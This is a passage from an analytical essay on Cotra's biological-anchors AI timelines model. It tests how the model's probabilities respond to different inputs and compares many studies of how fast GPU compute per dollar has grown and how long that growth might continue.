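| Short horizon | 100 | 87% | 20% | 17.3 |
| Genome | 1,000 | 73% | 10% | 7.3 |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 | 61% | 30% | 18.3 |
| Long horizon | about 1,000 | 19% | 15% | 2.8 |
| Evolution | about 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 0.3 |

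The total for 2050 is 51%. The same calculation gives 8% for 2030 and 80% for 2100. The published figures are about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* reports a median date of 2052. The agreement is weak evidence for the simplified model, because the width of three orders of magnitude was chosen to give results close to Cotra's. Still, the model is good enough for seeing which inputs matter.

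In 2050, more than two thirds of the probability comes from the short- and medium-horizon anchors. By then, the lifetime anchor has contributed almost all the probability it can, while the evolution anchor has contributed very little. In 2030, the short-horizon anchor supplies half of the 8% probability and the lifetime anchor another third.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows what happens to the simplified model when one input changes and the rest stay as they were.

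| Change | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 51% | 80% |
| Largest run in 2025 costs $100 million | 5% | 51% | 80% |
| Spending doubles every 4 years | 7% | 44% | 80% |
| Budget stays at $1 billion for ever | 6% | 29% | 59% |
| Spending limit is 0.1% of GDP | 8% | 43% | 75% |
| A dollar buys 9.5 times as much in 2025 | 12% | 58% | 80% |
| Price halves every 3.5 years | 8% | 44% | 80% |
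| Price halves every 5 years | 7% | 38% | 70% |
| Requirements halve every 5 years | 7% | 41% | 80% |
| Requirements halve every year | 12% | 53% | 80% |
| Requirements halve every year, with no limit | 12% | 78% | 90% |
| All requirements 100 times higher | 3% | 34% | 69% |
| All requirements 100 times lower | 17% | 65% | 86% |

The size of the first budget has no effect by 2050, because a developer who starts at $100 million and doubles the budget every two years still reaches the GDP limit just before then. Freezing budgets, however, lowers the probability that enough compute is affordable by 22 percentage points.

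*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gives 3.5 years as its preferred estimate of the price halving time over the preceding decade. Using this value lowers the 2050 probability by seven percentage points but doesn't change the 2100 probability, because FLOP per dollar still reaches its ceiling in 2099. Slower price declines therefore affect the probability much more in the middle of the century than at the end, unless the ceiling is also lower.

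Making algorithmic progress two and a half times as fast adds only two percentage points to the probability in 2050, because the main anchors have reached their limits by then either way. Removing the limits as well adds another 25 points. Cotra's limits mattered at least as much to her result as her rates, though the rates have received most of the attention.

Plausible changes in the growth of hardware prices or spending have too little time to affect the probability for 2030 much. The compute requirement has a larger effect. Raising it a hundredfold lowers the probability to 3%, while reducing it by the same factor raises the probability to 17%.

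### The same model with other forecasters' inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a more realistic set of changes because other people supplied the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. They worked in teams and exchanged arguments in writing.

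Three of the questions relate to Cotra's inputs. They covered the lowest price of computing speed on a widely used processor, the amount spent on compute in the largest AI experiment, and how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier than in 2012. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. They weren't asked for growth rates, so Hadshar calculated these from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 for price and spending, and for 2024 and 2030 for efficiency. She then put the results into Cotra's spreadsheet without changing the required-compute distribution.

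| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price halving time (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Spending doubling time (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
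| Halving time of requirements (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |

The spending doubling time in Cotra's column is 2.5 years, although she derived two years for 2025 to 2040 and expected growth to slow afterwards. With the longer doubling time, spending reaches the GDP limit in 2047 instead of 2042, which makes little difference to the probability for 2050.

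The price row uses Cotra's 2020 figure, on which the published probabilities are based. In 2022 she raised it 9.5 times, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. The newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100, big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and utilisation had improved from a third to about a half. Together these changes imply an increase of between 6 and 14 times, which is consistent with hers. The superforecasters' starting price was thus more optimistic than Cotra's 2020 figure and more pessimistic than her 2022 figure. Their question was about the retail price of a chip, so it left out the discounts.

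Spending accounts for most of the difference in the results. The largest budget in 2050 is about $275 million on the superforecasters' median inputs and $510 billion in the worked calculation, a factor of about 1,850. FLOP per dollar differs by a factor of only 8.5. Hadshar also found that the doubling time of spending was the biggest single driver. Many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to their estimate of what recent training runs cost, around $10 million, whereas Cotra had worked backwards from what a company could pay.

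With the superforecasters' median inputs, the simplified model gives probabilities of 4%, 18% and 64%, close to Hadshar's 3%, 20% and 60%. This comparison is a better test than the one with Cotra's results, because no part of the model was adjusted to fit Hadshar's numbers.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, though their question was about image classification, where she expected progress to be unusually fast. Hadshar lengthened their halving time by a factor of 1.7, roughly the adjustment Cotra had made to such data, and the output hardly changed, probably because of the limits on algorithmic gains.

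The "most aggressive" column combines the superforecasters' 5th-percentile forecasts for hardware costs with their 95th-percentile forecasts for spending and algorithms, and the "most conservative" column does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two as a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate, but each column sets every input to an extreme in the same direction. If the errors in the inputs were independent, such a combination would have less than a one in twenty chance of occurring, and the true 90% range would be narrower than 7% to 32%. The interval is about right only if cheap hardware, high spending and fast algorithmic progress tend to occur together.

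Even the probabilities in the aggressive column are lower than Cotra's. The experts were more divided, and their most aggressive inputs gave a probability of about 51% by 2050. Only 14 to 21 of them answered these questions, and most were not AI specialists.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a 35% chance that the compute is affordable by 2070, but this is not their forecast of transformative AI. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, which some people might not expect even from very capable AI. Hadshar also thinks it unlikely that the participants would have accepted Cotra's assumptions, and nobody asked them how much compute such a system would need. The rerun therefore shows only the effect of disagreement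 about prices, budgets and algorithms, and holds fixed the larger uncertainty about how much compute is needed.

### Fixed growth rates

Cotra's model uses a probability distribution for the compute requirement but a single number for each growth rate. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that this makes the output overconfident and that the halving times should be distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made the same objection earlier and concluded that a forecast that accounted for this uncertainty would be too wide to reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates by much.

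Suppose, for example, that the compute requirement is equally likely to be a thousand, a million or a billion times what a developer can afford today. A forecaster first assumes that affordable compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, then allows that growth could equally well be 0.2 or 0.4, which average out to the same rate.

| Requirement, relative to today | Wait at 0.3 a year | Wait at 0.4 a year | Wait at 0.2 a year |
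|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand times | 10 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Million times | 20 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| Billion times | 30 years | 22.5 years | 45 years |

With the fixed rate, the wait is between 10 and 30 years. With two possible rates, it is between 7.5 and 45 years, with a one-in-six chance of being under eight years and the same chance of being over thirty. The longest wait changes much more than the shortest because the wait is the distance divided by the growth rate, so a slow rate lengthens it more than a fast rate shortens it. The average wait rises from 20 years to 22.5 even though the average growth rate is unchanged.

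A reader replying to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* correctly pointed out that anyone who accepts the objection should also put more probability on dates before 2030. The effect is tiny in Cotra's case, though. If affordable effective compute in 2030 is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than projected, the simplified model's probability for that year rises from 8.3% to 8.8%.

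Doubt about the growth rates widens Cotra's forecast only slightly because her requirement distribution is already wide, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 orders of magnitude in the simplified model. Her inputs and the superforecasters' inputs give estimates of affordable compute in 2050 that differ by 4.2 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who gave the two equal odds would add a standard deviation of 2.1. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total would rise from 4.6 to about 5.0, an increase of less than a tenth. The forecaster's probability that enough compute is affordable in 2050 would still drop from 46% to 33%, halfway between the two published results. Doubt about the growth rates changes Cotra's answer mainly when the alternatives lie on one side of her estimate. For a forecaster with a narrow requirement distribution, the growth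 rates would be the main source of uncertainty.

Hobbhahn's own revision shows how much the choice of values matters. In his best guess, compute requirements halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and hardware prices fall slightly more slowly than Cotra assumed. He gives less weight to the genome and evolution anchors, and assumes that a transformative model runs on about a third of the brain's computing power, whereas Cotra assumed ten times the brain's.

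Cutting the model's speed by a factor of 30 lowers the neural network anchors by nearly three orders of magnitude. A faster model also has more parameters and needs more data, so, as Cotra notes, a tenfold change in speed changes training compute by about a hundredfold.

| Chance that the compute is affordable | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2025 | 2028 |
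| 50% | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 75% | 2085 | 2052 | 2058 |

In his overall view, Hobbhahn tried to add some of the missing uncertainty by hand. He also made every date in that column later than in his best guess, including the earliest one, to allow for wars, pandemics and economic crises, which can delay a training run but seldom bring one forward. By December 2023 he thought all his estimates had been too late, and his median for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier.

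A Monte Carlo model like Sandberg's avoids fixed inputs by sampling each growth rate from a distribution. Building one is fairly simple, but choosing the distributions and deciding whether to sample the growth rates independently takes more work.

### Inputs that move together

The formula multiplies price, spending and algorithmic progress as if they were independent, but a surprise in one is likely to affect the others. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* suggests that algorithmic progress may depend partly on hardware, so a forecaster who expects hardware to improve more slowly should expect the same of algorithms. Researchers with more compute can try more ideas, and some methods show their advantage only at large scale.

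Capabilities also affect spending. Several XPT teams argued that developers would spend more on AI as it created more value. One argument was that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high. Cotra's ceiling grows with GDP at 3% a year, regardless of what AI has achieved. But an AI system that is not yet transformative might speed up economic growth and so raise the limit on later spending.

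In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress follows a schedule set in advance. Hobbhahn adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up that progress. Developers already use AI to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, to write prompts and to help with research. If these uses grow, algorithmic progress should speed up as more compute becomes affordable.

Other links work in the opposite direction, with one input making up for a shortfall in another. Some XPT participants expected cheaper compute and better algorithms to reduce how much developers needed to spend. Others thought a shortage of compute would push researchers to look harder for efficiency.

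The spread of the forecast depends on whether the three inputs tend to move together or offset one another. Suppose each input, projected to 2050, has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the inputs are independent, their product has a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If they are perfectly correlated, it is three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. If they tend to offset one another, it is less than 1.7. Feedback from AI to budgets and research would mostly raise the chance of early dates, because fast progress in one input would speed up the others. A hardware slowdown that also slowed algorithmic progress and reduced investor interest would raise the chance of very late dates.

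## How fast the price of compute has fallen

Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years means a dollar buys about 32% more compute each year. Studies of chips released since 2006 put the actual growth between 26% and 49% a year. After ten years, a dollar buys about ten times as much compute at the lower rate and 54 times as much at the higher one. The studies disagree mainly because they measured different things.

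### Four prices for one chip

Compute on the Nvidia H100, the AI chip buyers spent the most on in 2023 and 2024, has at least four prices.

The simplest measure of the price of compute is the purchase price of the chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists the H100's peak speed as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI later estimated that buyers paid around $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. At the 2025 price, the chip offers 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

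To train a model, a chip also needs a server, network links to other chips, and a building with power and cooling. If these bring the total cost to $40,000 per chip (a round figure for illustration), price-performance drops by about a third, to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

The third price is the hourly rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals from "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026. At 35% utilisation, the rented chip gives:

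9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $2.74 = 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

In the same week, the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, at which a dollar would buy only 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two figures come from different data, and the index gives more weight to large rentals, so the gap between them is not simply a discount. Prices also depend on the length of the contract, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for terms from on-demand to five years.

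The fourth price is the amortised cost. A developer who owns a cluster assigns each run a share of the purchase price equal to the share of the hardware's useful life that the run uses. Over two years at 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at $26,000 for the chip alone and 5.5 × 10¹⁷ at $40,000, its share of the cost of a whole cluster. Both figures double if the hardware lasts four years. Electricity makes less difference. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so two years of continuous use costs around $1,200 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling.

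Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cost of this one run depends on the method of counting:

| Method of counting | Cost of the run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the whole cluster | $400 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Rent at $3.53 an hour | $85 million | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rent at $2.74 an hour | $66 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cluster amortised over two years | $55 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
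| Chips alone, amortised over two years | $36 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cluster amortised over four years | $27 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The highest cost is about 15 times the lowest, for the same chips doing the same work. Published figures also depend on their assumptions. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI puts the best value among machine-learning chips at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nine times what a rented H100 yields in 2026. The 2023 figure is higher because it is for a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, running at its peak speed for two years, with no allowance for servers, electricity or imperfect utilisation.

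The choice of price matters less when estimating a growth rate. If utilisation, service life and the rental markup stay the same, all four measures improve at the same pace, so a forecaster can take the growth rate from a study of purchase prices and apply it to FLOP per dollar. Most studies measure purchase prices and peak speeds. Rents for a single chip model are a poor guide to the trend. H100 rents, for example, rose 4.6% in the month before mid-October 2026, although newer chips offered more speed per dollar.

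### The record before AI chips

The longest record is in the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, which estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did sums by hand. Nordhaus measured how much standard work a machine could do, and found that prices had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. Those statistics were typically based on the inputs to a computer.

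Progress was far from steady, so the average since 1900 hides large differences between periods. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), puts average efficiency growth since 1900 at 30% to 35% a year, after inflation. But in the century before the Second World War, efficiency improved perhaps tenfold, or about 2% a year. From 1940 to 2001 it grew by 55% a year, according to Nordhaus's 2001 version, which amounts to a gain of about 400 billion times over those 61 years.

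Progress then slowed. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years (78% a year) for a quarter of a century. For the cheapest hardware for 32-bit arithmetic from 2011 to 2017, it found that a tenfold gain was taking 10 to 16 years (15% to 26% a year). *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) included new types of chip and cloud computing, and concluded that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly and that the decline had slowed only since the mid-2010s. Some of the earlier slowdown that AI Impacts found may therefore come from looking only at 32-bit hardware.

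Before 2022, forecasters had few good studies of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. In 2018, the Median Group estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, and in 2019, Asya Bergal estimated that it doubled every 4.4 years. The Median Group later corrected errors in its data. Bergal also estimated a doubling time of 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic, but from only nine data points.

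### Which chips to count

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released by Nvidia, AMD and Intel between 2006 and 2021. It left out earlier models because programmers could not easily use them for anything except graphics. For each GPU it divided the peak 32-bit speed by the price, then fitted an exponential trend.

| GPUs in the trend | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
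|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Epoch identified the machine-learning GPUs by going through 75 papers on milestone models. The faster growth in this group may have little to do with better technology, because researchers used GPUs with middling price-performance in the early years and some of the best ones later. A laboratory that switches from average chips to excellent ones gets more for its money even if manufacturers improve nothing, but it can make that switch only once. The interval for this group is also wide enough to include the rate for all GPUs. Epoch concluded that 2.5 years was the most reliable figure and that anything below two years or above three was implausible.

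The best-value GPUs can be a poor basis for forecasting training compute, because the chip with the most 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar is often a gaming card, like the Radeon in the 2023 study. A large run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. The H100 has special links that carry 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection in an ordinary computer. A gaming card without such links may be useless for training a large model, even if it is cheap per FLOP/s.

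The 2023 study covers 47 chips common in machine learning, released from 2010 onwards, and has prices for 33 of them. Epoch adjusted release prices for inflation and spread them over two years. For chips that developers could only rent, such as Google's, it subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin from Google Cloud's hourly price. Price-performance for 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% interval from 1.6 to 2.9. This is close to the 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs in the 2022 study, but the studies share many chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

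### Number formats and tensor cores

By 2021 most developers no longer trained large models in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate small rounding errors, so developers can use shorter numbers, which take up less memory and need smaller circuits. Nvidia added hardware support for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor cores did 64 of each per cycle, multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third.

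According to Epoch AI, chips with tensor cores are on average about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 is about 15 times as fast. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take seven years at the usual pace for 32-bit speed. Developers who switched formats got this gain all at once, but any trend based on ordinary 32-bit speed omits it.

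In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group tried to measure this gain. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and found launch prices for 68. For each chip and number format, they used the speed of the fastest circuits available, which were ordinary cores in older chips and tensor cores in newer ones. For chips without 16-bit hardware, they used the 32-bit speed instead.

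| Arithmetic | Growth in FLOP/s per dollar | Growth with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40.8% a year | 49.7% a year |
| 32-bit | 31.3% a year | 39.6% a year |

Sparsity is a feature that lets recent chips skip multiplications by zero. It doubles the theoretical speed, but only if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. A training run without that pattern gets no speedup, so the rates without sparsity are safer for a forecast.

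Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's rate of 30% a year for both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The two nearly agree on 32-bit arithmetic but differ on 16-bit, where Epoch finds that speed, before dividing by price, grew by 36% a year and Del Sozzo and colleagues find 62%. Epoch tracks ordinary cores and tensor cores as separate series, so neither series includes the jump in speed from one type to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both take up space on the same chip, which leaves less room for other circuits. Nvidia's B300, for example, has fewer circuits for 64-bit arithmetic than its predecessors.

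The combined series is better for estimating the cost of past training runs, because developers did move to tensor cores, but projecting it forward is riskier. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the combined effect of 16-bit hardware and tensor cores at roughly tenfold, which is 14% a year over the 18 years of data. Without that gain, growth of 41% a year would have been roughly 24%. Developers can still move to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, and each halving of the length usually doubles the speed. Together, those two steps would give a factor of four, with little room for further halving.

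"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, shows how much a change of number format can inflate a trend. In one version, AI chips went from 19 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024, a roughly 1,000-fold increase, or about 138% a year. But the first figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to four accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another two. Without them, the increase is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Neither growth rate is adjusted for the rising price of the chips.

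Some differences between studies disappear once the units match. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite work by Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given computing speed fell by about 24% a year across a broad range of GPUs. At that rate, a dollar buys 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much computing speed each year, so speed per dollar grows by 32% a year. This result, which leaves out tensor cores, is almost the same as the 31% and 33% from the other 32-bit studies.

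### What buyers actually bought

A trend fitted to a list of chips gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many were sold. In 2026, Epoch AI published a series that weights chips by sales. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it divided the total computing speed of all AI chips sold by the amount buyers paid for them. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others.

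Epoch multiplied each chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 100 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 200 on 8-bit numbers scores 1,600 either way, so a manufacturer usually can't improve the score just by shortening the numbers. Because nearly all the chips had circuits like tensor cores throughout the period, the series is a good test of whether growth continued after the big one-off gains were over.

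Performance per dollar has grown at a fitted rate of 49% a year after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, but the growth has been uneven. From early 2023 to mid-2024, it was only about 6% a year. After Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. In the third quarter of 2024, 71% of spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. By the end of 2025, 79% went to the Blackwell GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

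The result is sensitive to the method because there is so little data and only one change of generation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the 11 quarters between the first observation and the last, which is 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because performance per dollar was flat at first and then rose steeply. An exponential curve fits that pattern badly and starts well below the actual figure for early 2023.

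Epoch also seems to have used the GB300's speed with 4-bit numbers, which doesn't benefit a developer who trains with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A chip normally works twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, but Nvidia designed the GB300 to be especially fast at 4 bits. Epoch describes it as having roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues list speeds for the P100 and for the B300, which belongs to the same generation as the GB300. The ratio between those speeds is about 118 at 16 bits and 184 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit ratio is closer to Epoch's figure. Recalculating Epoch's series with the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

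### Which price, and in which dollars

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so these chips had no market price in the years Epoch AI studied. Epoch instead used its estimate of what each company pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices, by contrast, include Nvidia's large profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much.

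Whether this comparison is fair depends on who is training the model. For Google, the manufacturing cost is close to the right price, though it leaves out design costs. A developer who rents the same chips also pays Google's margin. This difference affects the level much more than the trend. Using only the Nvidia chips that Epoch lists by name, the fitted growth is 48% a year instead of 49%. The level still matters because a company with its own chips may be able to afford a given training run some years before a rival with the same budget.

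Prices for Nvidia's chips are also uncertain. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia typically announces no official retail price for its top chips, and big customers negotiate bulk deals. The researchers took launch prices from public databases and websites, and had to leave a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis. Epoch used reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. It lowered the H100's price each year but kept a single price for every other chip, so its series misses most discounts on chips as they age.

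Adjusting for inflation raises the annual rate by a few percentage points, because a chip whose price stays at $30,000 while other prices rise has become cheaper in real terms. Epoch's 49% is in constant dollars, and without the adjustment it is 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their prices. Adjusting for 2.5% inflation would raise their 41% to about 44%.

A forecast needs to adjust both spending and price-performance for inflation, or neither. Multiplying unadjusted spending by an inflation-adjusted gain in price-performance would overstate affordable compute by a factor of about 1.7 after 20 years, at the inflation rate implied by Epoch's two figures.

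The choice of price index matters less. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses consumer prices because they reflect what else people could have bought with the money, and because no price index exists for AI goods. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) uses a producer price index.

Rahman's study is also the only one of these to include the price of the server. According to Epoch AI, he divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server, including the links between the GPUs, by eight. His rate of 30% a year is lower than the recent rates for chips alone. That could mean the rest of the server has improved more slowly than the chips, but he also studied different chips over a different period, so the size of this effect is unclear.

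### The rates in one unit

The table converts every rate to annual growth in computing speed per dollar.

| Study and coverage | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) | Use in a forecast of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all computers, 1940–2001 | 55% | 1.6 | History only |
| AI Impacts, 25 years to the mid-2010s | 78% | 1.2 | History only |
| AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit hardware, 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 | Poor: wrong chips and format |
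| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 33% | 2.5 | Poor: many chips unsuited to training |
| Epoch AI 2022, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.1 | Fair: right chips, wrong format |
| Epoch AI 2022, best value each month | 26% | 3.0 | Poor: wrong chips and format |
| Epoch AI 2023, machine-learning chips | 39% | 2.1 | Fair: right chips, wrong format |
| Rahman, leading chips with their servers | 30% | 2.6 | Good for the cost of a cluster |
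| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 | Poor: wrong format |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 | Good for the long trend, but includes a one-off gain |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit with sparsity | 50% | 1.7 | Only for runs that can use sparsity |
| Epoch AI 2026, weighted by sales | 49% | 1.7 | Good for recent purchases, but probably too high for 16-bit training |
| The same, with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed | 40% | 2.1 | Best for recent chip costs |

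All the modern rates use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, but a chip can't sustain its highest clock speed for long without overheating. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar grew by only about 8% a year. If training runs increasingly have to wait for data, utilisation will fall and FLOP per dollar will grow more slowly than these rates. Utilisation has sometimes risen instead, but it can't exceed 100%.

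The best single estimate for training cost is therefore that compute per dollar grows about 40% a year, doubling every two years, with 30% to 50% as a reasonable range. A forecaster who is costing whole clusters should use a figure closer to 30%. Replacing Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years with two years would double the compute a dollar buys after ten years. On the evenly spread version of her distribution, that adds only about two percentage points to the probability that enough compute is affordable.

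## Whether the price will keep falling

A growth rate of 40% a year describes chips already sold. Projecting it to 2040 or 2050 assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements of the same size and that buyers will get the benefit in lower prices. Physical limits could make the first assumption wrong, and the second failed for a while in 2026, when rents for existing chips rose.

### Where a 144-fold gain would come from

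Cotra didn't only extend a trend line. She also listed where the gains of the next 20 years or so might come from, and *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her list:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with shorter numbers and faster links | 6 |
| Chip makers recover research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spread the price of a chip over more years | 2 |
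| Larger scale, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

These factors multiply to 144, which is growth of about 28% a year for 20 years. Her halving time of 2.5 years implies slightly faster growth, by a factor of 256 over the same period.

The first two factors make chips better, and the other three make them cheaper. The fall in price depends partly on chips improving more slowly. A manufacturer that replaces its design every two years must recover the cost of each design quickly, and its customers write off their chips quickly because better ones are coming. If designs stop changing, both can spread their costs over more years. Cotra could therefore expect prices to fall for some time after chips stopped getting faster. But these savings are limited, because each halving of the yearly cost requires keeping a chip twice as long, first for four years instead of two, then for eight.

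Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is about six orders of magnitude above the level of the early 2020s, half as many as the industry had gained in the previous 60 years. She acknowledged that the price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model, and the list shows why, since it accounts for only 2.2 of the six orders of magnitude. The remaining gain of about 7,000 times would have to come from something not on the list, possibly optical computing or another new technology.

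### Smaller transistors and more cores

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates that progress with current designs will end much earlier. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that do the arithmetic, explained almost all the growth in speed.

Transistor size and core count both have limits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that manufacturers cannot shrink a transistor below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, manufacturers can fit more cores on a chip only by using fewer transistors per core, and the smallest number per core in the data is already 600,000. They sampled values for these limits 1,000 times. The median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of growth in cores. Projected speed then levels off at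 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches about 6.6 × 10¹³, so the remaining gain is 1.5-fold to 15-fold.

This limit applies to speed, not price. In the comments on *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. Their rough conversion of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar appears to be a slip, because that is how much computation one such chip would do in three years. Dividing by a price of $30,000 gives between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Allowing for tensor cores, which the model leaves out, and for utilisation of a third raises the range to between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 1.6 × 10¹⁹. The upper end is close to 144 times Cotra's 2020 figure and nearly five orders of magnitude below her ceiling.

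The model also leaves out chips with several layers of transistors. Epoch AI cites an estimate that density could still rise 20-fold to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. But stacking may hardly lower the cost per transistor, because each layer needs its own passes through the factory's machines, and every pass can ruin the chip.

### Energy, number formats and factories

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy an operation could use on a chip built with CMOS, the technology in nearly all present-day chips. These chips use energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, and lose some through leaking current. Ho and colleagues put the minimum energy of a switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and assumed that one operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.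 The middle of those ranges gives 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Including the wires and the leakage lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Wires matter so much because the energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire barely falls when transistors shrink.

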